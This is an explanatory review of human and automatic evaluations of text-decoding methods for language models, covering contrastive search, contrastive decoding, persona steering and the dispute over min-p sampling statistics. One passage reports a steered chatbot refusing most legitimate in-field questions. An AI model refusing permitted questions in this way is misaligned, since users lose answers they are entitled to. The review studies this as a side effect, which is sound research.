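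The full method uses beam search with a width of 5 to look for the continuation with the highest total score. The weak model receives only the last token of the prompt, which makes it worse at staying on topic, so the contrast raises the scores of on-topic text.

### Contrastive search against greedy decoding and sampling

The ratings from the task most like a chatbot's work are in the paper that introduced contrastive search. Su and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on everyday conversations in English and Chinese, then had them write the next reply in 200 conversations from each dataset. Five raters scored every reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the English results for the model with the additional training.

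| Source of reply | Coherence | Fluency | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.31 | 3.50 | 2.94 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 3.19 | 3.45 | 2.79 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 2.75 | 3.59 | 3.39 |
| Contrastive search | 3.73 | 3.85 | 3.46 |
| Person | 4.11 | 3.98 | 3.74 |

Greedy replies fitted the conversation better than top-p replies but were less informative, a trade-off that a single overall rating would have hidden. Contrastive search scored highest of the four methods on every criterion, although its small lead over top-p in informativeness was not statistically significant. The raters' Fleiss's kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across the criteria and languages, showing much stronger agreement than in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

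On the English model without the additional training, contrastive search scored 3.27, 3.41 and 2.82, almost the same as greedy decoding, as the formula predicts when all the similarities are high. On the Chinese model, which needed no such training, contrastive search scored 3.28 for coherence, 3.84 for fluency and 3.06 for informativeness, while people's own replies scored 3.42, 3.76 and 3.20.

Contrastive search can also make text less fluent when the model doesn't suit it. When a small GPT-2 without the additional training continued Wikipedia articles, raters gave contrastive search 2.29 for fluency and top-p 3.32. It is therefore worth checking a model's representations before using the method.

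Su and Collier tested a larger model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that Zhang and colleagues used. The model continued the openings of 200 web documents for up to 200 tokens. Five raters compared contrastive search with one alternative at a time, judging coherence, fluency and informativeness together. The alternatives included typical sampling, which keeps the tokens whose improbability is closest to the average expected at that position.

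The table shows the ratings alongside three automatic measures. Word variety and average probability are calculated as in the comparison by Garces Arias and colleagues, with the probabilities here coming from Meta's OPT-2.7B. MAUVE scores, out of 100, how closely a collection of machine-written passages matches a collection of human-written ones.

| Source of text | Word variety | Average probability per token | MAUVE | Raters preferred contrastive search | Raters preferred this source |
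|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 56% | 8 | not rated | not rated |
| Beam search, width 4 | 4 | 63% | 5 | not rated | not rated |
| Typical, 0.95 | 88 | 11% | 50 | 71.2% | 13.5% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 91 | 10% | 90 | 68.7% | 16.6% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 94 | 6% | 88 | 64.2% | 20.3% |
| Contrastive search | 93 | 22% | 87 | | |
| Human writers | | | | 19.9% | 22.2% |

Contrastive search produced text about as varied as sampling did, but at least twice as probable per token. The likelihood trap, in which ratings rise with probability until the text becomes repetitive, suggests that people should rate such text well. MAUVE scores did not reflect the improvement, and were slightly lower for contrastive search than for either top-k or top-p sampling.

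Raters called 57.9 per cent of the comparisons with human text a tie. That is impressive for a model of this size, but the passages were short, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that there is none. In another test, with passages of up to 64 tokens in 16 languages, raters preferred contrastive search to top-p in every language. The margin was narrowest in Hindi (47.9 to 31.3 per cent) and widest in Chinese (92.7 to 2.4 per cent). Raters significantly preferred human text to contrastive search only in Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Russian.

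The comparison with sampling is not quite fair, however. Contrastive search is deterministic, so the same prompt always gets the same reply and the entropy of its replies is zero. The sampling methods ran at p = 0.95 or k = 50, towards the diverse end of their range, where Zhang and colleagues found lower ratings. Su and Collier had chosen those settings based on MAUVE scores. A temperature of 0.7 or a p of 0.5 might have closed much of the gap, but their raters never saw text generated at either setting. The word variety in the table measures repetition within a passage, not differences between replies, so a chatbot could score 93 and still give every user the same story.

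Better models may also benefit less from contrastive search, since top-p sampling with Mistral 7B ranked about as well as contrastive search in a small human evaluation by Garces Arias and colleagues.

### Contrastive decoding against sampling

Li and colleagues recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, where around 20 of about 60 people passed a qualifying test. Those who passed read pairs of continuations, up to 256 tokens long, of news, Wikipedia and fiction texts. They chose which continuation was more coherent and which was more fluent, or said that the two were similar. The strong models were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and OPT-13B, each paired with the smallest model of its family.

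Across the six combinations of model and genre, raters found contrastive decoding more coherent than top-p at 0.95 in an average of 64 per cent of comparisons and less coherent in 25 per cent. The advantage in fluency was much smaller, at 49 to 36 per cent, and was statistically significant in only one combination. For stories by GPT-2 XL, raters found top-p more fluent, by 49 to 40 per cent. Contrastive decoding therefore mostly helped passages stay on topic, which matters in a passage of 256 tokens but probably much less in a two-sentence reply.

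The lead in coherence was also smaller for the better model, averaging 35 percentage points with OPT-13B and 43 with GPT-2 XL, mainly because raters called more of the OPT pairs similar. The difference comes from only two models and did not appear in fiction, so it is at most weak evidence that stronger models gain less.

Like contrastive search, standard contrastive decoding, which uses beam search, always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Li and colleagues also tested a version that draws tokens at random in proportion to the exponential of their scores. Raters preferred the beam-search version for coherence by 54 to 42 per cent with GPT-2 XL and 47 to 37 per cent with OPT-13B. A chatbot could therefore keep the contrastive scoring and still vary its replies, with some loss of quality. The raters did not compare the random version with ordinary sampling, which is the comparison a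 chatbot developer would need.

### Contrastive search against contrastive decoding

Li and colleagues' raters did not see any text from contrastive search. A month later, *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared it directly with contrastive decoding, using GPT-2 XL, 150 prompts and four native speakers as raters. For contrastive decoding, Su and Xu used the texts that its inventors had released.

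| Genre | Preferred contrastive search | Preferred contrastive decoding | MAUVE, search | MAUVE, decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 68.5% | 29.5% | 84 | 92 |
| Wikipedia | 65.0% | 33.0% | 78 | 91 |
| Fiction | 67.0% | 32.0% | 85 | 93 |

In every genre, raters chose contrastive search about twice as often as contrastive decoding, but contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE score. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences. They may be right, but text length explains part of the conflict, because the passages ran to 256 tokens and the MAUVE scores covered only the first 128. Some of the contrastive decoding passages start well and get worse later. One about the Korean War ends by repeating "company" and "platoon", and a story ends in a string of "I. I. I."

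The MAUVE score that contradicted the raters left out half of each passage. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, calculated MAUVE on up to 256 tokens instead. On Wikipedia prompts, contrastive search then scored higher than contrastive decoding, by 83 to 78 with GPT-2 XL and 83 to 79 with OPT-6.7B. On news, the two methods scored within about a point of each other.

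Automatic measures of coherence are no more reliable for choosing between the two methods. Li and colleagues measured how close a continuation's overall meaning was to the prompt's, and contrastive decoding scored higher. Su and Xu measured how probable the continuation was according to another model, and contrastive search scored higher, with about 25 per cent per token on news compared with 12 per cent for contrastive decoding. Each method therefore did better on the measure used in the paper that recommended it. Part of the reason may be that a continuation that keeps repeating the prompt's key words will score well on similarity of meaning.

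The human result also warrants caution, for two reasons. Yixuan Su is the first author of both the comparison and the original paper on contrastive search. In addition, the raters were asked which text a person was more likely to have written, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness. Their answers therefore show which text seemed more human, which may not be the more useful one.

The two methods were much closer in an indirect comparison by a separate team, Ji and colleagues. Their own method generates 25 candidate passages and picks among them so that average repetition, coherence and other measures match those of human text. Three Mechanical Turk workers compared its output with that of each alternative on 100 Wikipedia prompts. The table shows its lead over each alternative in percentage points, so a smaller number means the alternative did better.

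| Alternative | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | 19 | 12 | 21 |
| Contrastive search | 19 | 18 | 8 |
| Top-p | 21 | 51 | 15 |

Contrastive search looks somewhat more informative here and contrastive decoding slightly more coherent, but with 100 prompts neither gap is convincing. Both contrastive methods did far better than top-p on coherence. Three separate teams found this advantage, which makes it the most trustworthy result about contrastive methods, at least for base models from 2019 to 2022. It is much less certain that contrastive search beats contrastive decoding two to one.

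### Chat-tuned models, tone and persona

Human ratings of contrastive methods on chat-tuned models are hard to find, even in papers from 2025 and 2026. Researchers have mostly used the idea of a contrast for other purposes. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) mentions its use to reduce toxic language and false statements and to bring replies closer to human preferences.

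The uses of contrastive decoding most relevant to tone compare the same model's probabilities under two prompts. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) runs the model once with a fact about the user, such as "I am a toddler", and once without it. It then increases the difference between the two sets of probabilities, so that an explanation of Newton's second law is better suited to a toddler.

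Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do the same with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The score of each token is

z_custom + α × (z_custom − z_default)

where z_custom is the token's logit under the developer's prompt and z_default is its logit under a plain prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's probability under the custom prompt by (p_custom / p_default) to the power α, and then rescales.

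A modest change in α can change which reply is most likely. Suppose a chatbot playing a six-year-old is asked for the melting point of iron. Under the child prompt, the correct number has a probability of 0.60 and "dunno" has 0.10. Under the default prompt, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.01. At α = 0, the number is six times as likely as "dunno". At α = 1, the weights are 0.60 × (0.60/0.90) = 0.40 for the number and 0.10 × (0.10/0.01) = 1.0 for "dunno", so "dunno" is two and a half times as likely. At α = 2, it is more than 37 times as likely.

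The effects on real models are large too. When told to play a weak student, the chat-tuned model Qwen 2.5 14B still answered 91 per cent of maths questions correctly, but at α = 2 this fell to 11 per cent. When it was told to play a strong student, however, its accuracy also fell, from 92.5 to 75.5 per cent.

In another test, Dong and colleagues told chatbots to answer questions in one field only. At α = 2, Llama 3.1 8B refused 81 per cent of out-of-field questions, up from 18 per cent, but it accepted only 44 per cent of legitimate questions, down from 99 per cent. They reduced this side effect by replacing the default prompt with one that described the unwanted behaviour of an assistant that answers everything. The model then accepted 97 per cent of legitimate questions and refused 55 per cent of out-of-field questions.

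All of these scores are automatic. They show that the method makes a chatbot follow its instructions more strongly, but not whether people would like the result. Users would presumably dislike a medical chatbot that refuses half of their medical questions.

A stronger persona may not be better. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, found that chatbots already overuse the personas they receive. For example, a chatbot whose persona includes a dog may mention the dog when the user is talking about a job interview. On messages unrelated to the persona, a standard automatic measure of persona consistency rose from 0.11 with no persona to 0.92 with a full one, although ignoring the persona would have been more natural. A developer who tuned α to maximise such a score could easily make conversations worse.

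Shin and colleagues' own remedy, which they call "self-contrastive", subtracts a fixed pattern from the model's internal activations before the model computes any token probabilities. It is therefore different from contrastive decoding and could work with any decoding method.

At least one recent paper has tested the original form of contrastive decoding, which contrasts a strong model with a weak one, on stylised dialogue. *Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026) paired Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-4B on 1,332 prompts and used a judge model to score the replies. Contrastive decoding scored 3.75 for strength of style, while the paper's proposed training method scored 4.40. The paper presents this as a weakness of contrastive decoding, but the strong model in the contrastive pair had not been trained in the required styles, while the higher-scoring model had. This difference in training could account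 for the whole gap.

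## The dispute over human ratings of min-p sampling

Most ratings of contrastive methods are of text from base models that are now several years old. Min-p sampling, which discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, has been rated on a newer and far larger model, Llama 3 70B. Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed the method, concluded from these ratings that readers preferred min-p. Critics re-analysed the same scores and found little support for that conclusion.

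Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p in an oral session at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. According to Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, about 1 per cent of submissions get an oral, and the min-p paper had the 18th highest review scores. The min-p paper's main claim is that the method improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Min-p's cut makes text less varied at any given temperature, so a gain in diversity has to come from making higher temperatures usable.

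### The original study

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 70 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All were fluent in English and used AI several times a week. Sixteen failed the attention checks, which left 54.

Every participant read the same stories, which Llama 3 70B had written for the prompt "Write me a creative story?" It used min-p, top-p and plain sampling, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 and at two diversity settings. The low-diversity setting used a base value of 0.2 for min-p and p = 0.1 for top-p, and the high-diversity setting used 0.05 and 0.9. Participants read three stories for each combination and gave two scores from 1 to 10, one for quality and one for how different the stories felt. The table shows the average scores for min-p and top-p.

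| Setting | Quality, min-p | Quality, top-p | Diversity, min-p | Diversity, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity, T = 1 | 7.06 | 5.96 | 5.83 | 2.40 |
| Low diversity, T = 2 | 7.62 | 5.43 | 6.91 | 1.83 |
| Low diversity, T = 3 | 7.74 | 5.75 | 7.60 | 2.25 |
| High diversity, T = 1 | 8.02 | 7.67 | 7.74 | 7.04 |
| High diversity, T = 2 | 7.98 | 7.75 | 7.96 | 7.66 |
| High diversity, T = 3 | 7.57 | 7.11 | 7.66 | 7.49 |

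According to the paper, min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings", and the difference was statistically significant in a paired t-test (p < 0.05). A paired t-test averages the differences between each person's two scores and estimates how often chance alone would produce an average at least that large.

The statement describes the averages correctly, since min-p is ahead in all twelve comparisons. The problems are the size of the leads and what the t-test tested.

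### The missing scores and the pooled test

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) examined the raw ratings published by Nguyen and colleagues. They found that the original paper described only a comparison between min-p and top-p and omitted all the scores for plain sampling, which made up a third of the total. Plain sampling is the obvious baseline for a truncation method because comparing against it shows whether truncation helped at all.

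They also objected to the t-test. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the min-p team said publicly that they had pooled the scores from every temperature, both diversity settings and both criteria into a single test. Such a test can show that min-p scored higher on average over the chosen settings, but not that it scored higher in each of them.

Min-p's average lead over top-p is misleading, because about 90 per cent of it comes from the low-diversity setting. The lead averages 3.19 points in the low-diversity rows of the table and 0.37 points in the high-diversity rows. Top-p's "low diversity" setting is p = 0.1, which keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10 per cent, so it is nearly the same as greedy decoding. Three stories written that way will be almost identical, and participants gave them about 2 out of 10 for diversity.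 Min-p's "low diversity" setting, a base value of 0.2, is much less strict, since it keeps every token at least a fifth as probable as the top one.

A researcher could make min-p's pooled lead over top-p as large as they liked by adding more settings where top-p does badly. According to Schaeffer, the min-p paper's first author said publicly that the low-diversity settings "were quite experimental" and advised critics to focus on the high-diversity ones. That advice is reasonable, but following it removes most of the evidence for the original claim.

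### Twelve tests and the Bonferroni correction

Schaeffer and colleagues then ran twelve separate tests in the high-diversity setting, comparing min-p with two other methods on two criteria at three temperatures. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for min-p. The table gives the p-values.

| Comparison | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, min-p over plain sampling | 0.370 | 0.260 | 0.001 |
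| Quality, min-p over top-p | 0.023 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
| Diversity, min-p over plain sampling | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.201 |
| Diversity, min-p over top-p | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

Five of the twelve p-values are below 0.05, but running many tests makes false alarms likely. If two methods are equally good, one test at the 0.05 level has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference. With twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at 5 per cent or less by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042. The only result that meets this threshold is min-p's lead over plain sampling in quality at a temperature of 3.

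The critics add that a claim that min-p is "consistently" better must meet an even stricter standard. All twelve comparisons would have to be significant, but the largest p-value is 0.378.

This defeats the claim of consistent superiority, but it does not show that the methods are equally good. The Bonferroni correction is conservative, so it will often miss small differences that are real. Min-p scored higher in all twelve comparisons, and five had uncorrected p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Those five results are weaker evidence than they look, because the tests share raters and min-p scores and so are not independent. For quality at a temperature of 2, the published figures are compatible with min-p scoring anywhere from about 0.2 points below top-p to about 0.6 points above it. A lead of half a point on a ten-point scale would be worth having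 if it came without drawbacks.

A more basic weakness, which neither side's tests address, is that everyone rated the same three stories for each combination of settings, all from one prompt. The tests therefore estimate what other people would think of those particular stories. They provide much weaker evidence about other stories generated with the same settings, and adding more raters would not help.

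### What participants wrote

At the end of the survey, participants explained in a sentence or two which model they had liked most. The min-p paper reports that participants "frequently noted" that min-p's stories were more coherent and creative. Schaeffer and colleagues recorded which method each person preferred, based on these comments, and published their coding. By their count, more people preferred plain sampling than min-p, and min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p.

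The critics did this coding themselves, and some comments, such as "very head to head", are ambiguous. Plain sampling was also "Model A" throughout the survey, so some participants may have favoured whatever they read first. Even so, the comments show no clear preference for min-p, and they fit poorly with the scores, which were slightly higher for min-p than for plain sampling. Schaeffer suggests that participants may have judged differently once they could look back over the whole survey, but calls this speculation.

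Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute plain sampling's good marks to participants overlooking broken text. One story, generated with plain sampling at a temperature of 3, contains the words "water cascader down massive cavern, shaping stones sculptors dreamed to duplicate". Participants gave it 7 or 8 out of 10, while ChatGPT and Claude gave it 3 or 4. The example is fair, but it counts against the whole study, because if participants didn't notice broken sentences, their scores for min-p are no more reliable than their scores for the other methods.

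### The second study

After hearing from the critics, the min-p team ran a new study and added it to the paper. They recruited participants with experience of judging AI output, paid them more, and allowed 45 minutes instead of 30. They replaced the three short samples with one complete story per setting and told participants to penalise incoherence. They also dropped top-p at 0.1 and used more common settings of 0.9 and 0.95 for top-p, and 0.1 and 0.05 for min-p.

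The min-p researchers also changed the software. They say that the Hugging Face library, which they used originally, applies temperature after min-p has cut the unlikely tokens, so min-p acts on the model's original probabilities. The new software, vLLM, applies temperature first, which is the more common order and the one they designed min-p for. They think this explains why the original study found such small differences.

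The order can explain only part of the difference. Plain sampling makes no cut, so the order cannot affect it, yet its stories were readable enough to score 7 or 8 out of 10 at a temperature of 3 in the earlier test and scored only about 1 at a temperature of 2 in the later one. The longer stories and stricter instructions may be responsible, or the older software may have been applying some other limit, such as a default top-k setting.

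The table shows the new averages at temperatures of 1 and 2. Plain sampling appears twice because participants rated it once alongside each pair of settings.

| Method | Quality, T = 1 | Quality, T = 2 | Diversity, T = 1 | Diversity, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 7.43 | 1.03 | 6.70 | 1.07 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 6.67 | 7.37 | 6.23 | 6.97 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 7.57 | 7.50 | 6.97 | 7.10 |
| Plain sampling | 7.20 | 1.30 | 6.50 | 1.33 |
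| Top-p, 0.95 | 7.20 | 1.37 | 6.53 | 1.37 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 7.33 | 6.03 | 6.63 | 7.80 (disputed) |

At a temperature of 1, min-p leads plain sampling in quality by 0.14 and 0.13 points. The two ratings of plain sampling, in effect an accidental A/A test, differ by 0.23, which is more than either lead. Min-p's lead over top-p at 0.9 is larger, at 0.90, but top-p at 0.9 unexpectedly scored better at a temperature of 2 than at 1, which suggests that its one story at 1 was a poor one.

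At a temperature of 2, plain sampling and top-p at 0.95 fall to between 1 and 1.4, while min-p at 0.05 still gets 6.03 for quality. Nguyen and colleagues report the same pattern at a temperature of 3. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p outscores both other methods in some of these conditions, but point out that min-p itself scores worse there than in other conditions. A writer who wants good stories could leave the temperature at 1 and use any of the methods.

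That argument partly depends on one disputed number. The paper gives min-p at 0.05 a diversity score of 7.80 at a temperature of 2, the highest in the table. If that is right, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers quality by 1.3 points and raises diversity by 1.2, which some writers would gladly accept. The critics calculate from the published ratings that the score should be 5.80, in which case the higher temperature lowers both quality and diversity. The paper still gave 7.80 after the critics pointed this out.

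The new diversity scores are hard to interpret because raters judged diversity from a single story, whereas the original survey asked how different three stories felt from one another. The second study provides better evidence than the first about coherence but worse evidence about variety, which was half of the original claim.

### How unequal tuning creates a winner

Human ratings are expensive, so the min-p team also had GPT-4 Turbo judge each configuration against plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p in these comparisons and about ten times as much as plain sampling.

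Extra tuning gives a method more chances to score well by chance. The win rates have margins of error of about 3.7 percentage points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.9. If ten settings are all as good as the reference, so that each has a true win rate of 50 per cent, and their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 53 per cent on average. A method with only one such setting will average 50 per cent, so the method with ten will look about 3 points better even though the two are equally good.

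The best min-p result may have come from a lucky run. At a temperature of 1.5 and a base value of 0.1, min-p won 56.5 per cent of comparisons, but the same configuration with a different random seed won 52.9 per cent. The highest score in a long list tends to come from a lucky run, and a repeat usually falls back towards the average.

To remove this advantage, the critics gave the methods equal numbers of tries on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They tested 18 models (nine base models and their chat-tuned versions) at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six cut-off values each for top-k, top-p and min-p. They drew the same number of configurations at random for each method, recorded each method's best score, and repeated this 150 times. According to Schaeffer's summary, the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three.

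Nguyen and colleagues replied that the prompts had a format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied this format from the min-p team's own notebook. With the standard format, the results were nearly the same, except that min-p now did best on two chat-tuned Gemma 2 models.

The sweep is good evidence that unequal tuning can make one method appear to be the best. However, it used maths questions, which are marked right or wrong with no credit for variety, so it is not evidence about stories. It also recorded each method's best score at any temperature, and many of the models did best at low temperatures, so the test was unlikely to detect an advantage that appears mainly at high temperatures.

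Schaeffer finds the same problem in the p-less paper, where Tan and colleagues mostly compared their method with rivals at a single default setting. When they tried more settings for top-p on maths problems with Llama 2 7B, top-p's best score across a range of temperatures was 0.264, against 0.267 for p-less.

### Corrections and the state of the dispute

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the min-p team added the missing scores for plain sampling to the final conference version. The team also withdrew a statement that more than 54,000 software repositories used min-p, explaining that the figure came from a search with many false positives. Schaeffer objects that the team made these changes after peer review had ended, so no reviewer examined them. The team deserves credit for publishing the individual ratings, since the critics could not have found the errors without them.

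The critique has fared worse in peer review. Schaeffer wrote in April 2026 that conferences had rejected it several times, and that ICML, another leading conference, had referred it for an ethics review because of its accusatory tone. Reviewers also objected to its focus on one paper and suggested submitting it to a workshop instead. This is one side's account, and none of these objections concerns the twelve tests.

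Other researchers have used min-p to increase diversity. *Artificial Hivemind*, a prize-winning 2025 paper on how similar language models' replies are, found that 81 per cent of reply pairs were still very similar under min-p, and concluded that the problem must be fixed in training. Schaeffer objects that this is weak evidence about decoding in general, because nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity. He is right that the conclusion is too broad. Min-p can add variety only by making a higher temperature tolerable, so a test at an ordinary temperature would be bound to show little gain.

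### High temperatures

The critics concede that the data weakly suggest a benefit from min-p at higher temperatures, but note that every method performs worse there. The min-p team's maths results show both effects. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.4 per cent of problems correctly with either min-p at 0.05 or top-p at 0.9. At a temperature of 2, it answered 32.2 per cent correctly with min-p and 0.1 per cent with top-p. It answered 84.9 per cent correctly with greedy decoding, so a temperature of 2 is a poor choice for maths.

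For stories, however, a writer may accept somewhat lower quality to get ideas that the model would not otherwise produce. Nguyen and colleagues also mention generating varied training data, for which another research team chose min-p at a temperature of 1.5. In such uses, min-p's advantage matters if its high-temperature output is about as good as a well-tuned rival's lower-temperature output and more varied. In the original study's high-diversity setting, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 barely changed min-p's diversity score, from 7.74 to 7.66, but the team says the software applied temperature in the wrong order. The second study corrected the order but showed participants only one story at a time.

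## Ratings and behaviour of people who talked with the chatbot

The readers in the min-p studies judged finished stories, whereas people in a conversation see how a chatbot responds to their own messages and whether it keeps repeating itself. Between 2018 and 2020, several research teams had people chat with one model under different decoding methods and then rate the conversation. Companies have also run experiments on their users, but these mostly measure behaviour, such as how long people keep talking.

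The chatbots in the early studies were far weaker than current ones and had no training on human preferences. Their scores are only of historical interest, but some of these studies have more careful designs than most later ones.

### Weighted decoding

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed of these studies. Its chatbot was a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model. The researchers trained it on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which two strangers play characters and get to know each other. A few sentences, such as "I'm left handed", describe each character.

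They changed the chatbot's behaviour mainly through weighted decoding, which gives each possible next word v the score

log p(v) + a₁ × f₁(v) + a₂ × f₂(v) + …

where p(v) is the word's probability, each f is a feature of the word, such as how rare it is, and each a is a weight that the experimenter chooses. A positive weight favours words with the feature and a negative one discourages them.

Adding to a word's log probability multiplies its probability. Suppose the chatbot wrote "I love hiking" in an earlier turn and has now written "I love" again. The model gives "hiking" a probability of 0.60 and "cooking" 0.05. One feature equals 1 if a word would repeat a pair of words from an earlier turn, and 0 otherwise, so it applies only to "hiking". At a weight of −0.5, "hiking" counts as 0.60 × e^(−0.5) = 0.36, which is still higher than "cooking". At −3.5, it counts as 0.018, which is lower.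 A weight of minus infinity forbids the repetition. See and colleagues used a beam search of width 20, which adds up the adjusted log probabilities over the whole reply.

More than 100 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) tested each of the 28 chatbot configurations. Each person chatted for six turns and then answered eight questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The questions covered enjoyment ("engagingness" in the paper), interest, listening, curiosity about the other person, repetition, fluency, making sense, and whether the partner seemed to be a bot or a human.

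Some raters are much more generous than others, so See and colleagues calibrated the scores. They modelled each score as the sum of the configuration's quality, the rater's bias and random noise, and estimated all the qualities and biases together. If a rater who usually gives 3.5 gives one configuration a 3, and a rater who usually gives 2 gives another a 2.5, the first configuration has the higher raw score but the second has the higher calibrated score.

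### Repetition across turns

The table shows calibrated scores for the main configurations. The first column gives the share of word pairs repeated from the speaker's earlier turns, and the second gives the share of utterances that contain a question, both measured on held-out conversations. The last three chatbot rows use the same repetition control.

| Speaker | Repeated pairs | Questions | Engagement | Listening | Making sense | Humanness |
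|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 35.9% | 6.5% | 2.24 | 2.62 | 3.23 | 1.75 |
| Beam search | 46.9% | 80.9% | 2.29 | 2.47 | 3.35 | 1.71 |
| Repetition control | 0.7% | 50.0% | 2.82 | 3.10 | 3.58 | 2.40 |
| Rarer words, weight 4 | 0.05% | 45.5% | 2.96 | 3.20 | 3.54 | 2.44 |
| Trained to ask more | 0.8% | 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 3.47 | 2.35 |
| Person | 4.7% | 28.8% | 3.04 | 3.32 | 3.68 | 3.35 |

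Reducing repetition across turns improved the scores on all eight questions. Engagement rose by 0.53 over plain beam search, several times the uncertainty of about 0.1 in each score. Even a light penalty of −0.5 raised engagement to 2.54. Under beam search, only 0.3 per cent of word pairs repeated another in the same reply, so raters who saw one reply at a time would have had almost no chance of noticing the repetition across turns.

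The same model asked a question in about one in fifteen utterances with greedy decoding and in four out of five with beam search. People rated the chatbot more curious with beam search (2.42) than with greedy decoding (1.95), but they enjoyed the two about equally.

### Rare words, questions and relevance

To make replies more specific, See and colleagues used a feature that scores words from 0 for the most common to 1 for the rarest. A weight of 4 multiplies the rarest word's probability by about 55 and leaves the most common word's unchanged. At a weight of 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the output stops making sense. When told that its partner was studying law, the chatbot normally replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3, it also asked, "How long have you been studying?" With a weight of 7, it replied, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test".

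A weight of 4 raised engagement from 2.82 to 2.96 but lowered fluency from 3.53 to 3.45 and sense from 3.58 to 3.54. None of these differences is much larger than the uncertainty. The declines were clearer at a weight of 6, where fluency fell to 3.34 and sense to 3.41. At a weight of 8, engagement also fell, to 2.39.

See and colleagues were surprised that rarer words raised the interest rating only from 2.84 to 2.94. They showed other crowdworkers pairs of finished conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting. The version with a weight of 4 won 75.5 per cent of about 300 comparisons, and the one with a weight of 6 won 84.1 per cent. A high win rate among readers comparing conversations side by side may therefore correspond to only a small improvement for users.

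See and colleagues controlled how often the chatbot asked questions through training rather than decoding. They labelled their training examples so that the model learnt to ask questions at whatever rate they requested, which changes its word probabilities. Engagement was highest, at 2.99, when 65.7 per cent of utterances contained a question, more than twice the human rate of 28.8 per cent. It was only slightly lower, at 2.84, when only 2 per cent of the chatbot's utterances contained one. People rated the chatbot the best listener when the rate was 48.9 per cent. PersonaChat participants are told to get to know each other, which invites questions, and See and colleagues warn that people may be less patient with questions in real life.

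The most engaging version scored within 0.05 of a person on engagement but a full point lower on humanness. People could enjoy the conversation and still be fairly sure they were talking to a bot.

See and colleagues also disagreed with their own raters about a feature meant to make replies more relevant by favouring words close in meaning to the partner's last message. Asked whether it often went out for coffee, the chatbot without this feature answered that it did when it wasn't playing the piano. With the feature at a weight of 5, it replied, "I do, usually at starbucks." See and colleagues read 100 examples and concluded that the chatbot was less likely to ignore the user at this setting. The crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener than the same system without the feature (3.13 against 3.21) and thought it made less sense (3.41 against 3.70).

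They think the more responsive setting made more mistakes because it used rarer words, and that crowdworkers minded slight nonsense more than the researchers did and bland irrelevance less. The difference in listening ratings is small enough to be due to chance. Still, researchers who had relied on their own taste would have chosen a setting that the chatbot's users liked no better.

### Search, ranking and reply length

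See and colleagues took their calibration method from *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov, Miller and colleagues, 2018), which compared greedy decoding with two kinds of beam search. That study also used PersonaChat and a small recurrent network, with about 50 live conversations per method. After calibration, greedy decoding scored 2.30 out of 4 overall, beam search 2.70 and people 3.37. Iterative beam search, which runs several searches and keeps each away from replies similar to those already found, scored 2.67.

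The gap of 0.40 between greedy decoding and beam search is barely larger than its uncertainty. Raters also marked individual exchanges as good or bad, which gives firmer evidence of a difference. The calibrated share of bad exchanges was 54 per cent under greedy decoding and 27 per cent under beam search.

Kulikov and colleagues attribute the difference solely to the search algorithm, but their beam searches also had a rule against repeating a phrase within a reply. Greedy decoding evidently had no such rule, since one of its replies in the published transcripts is "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking." When See and colleagues compared greedy decoding with beam search without a rule against repetition in either, engagement was nearly the same. The rule may therefore explain much of the difference. A larger follow-up, *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019), collected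 1,516 conversations from 332 people but divided them among 29 search strategies, which again left only about 50 for each.

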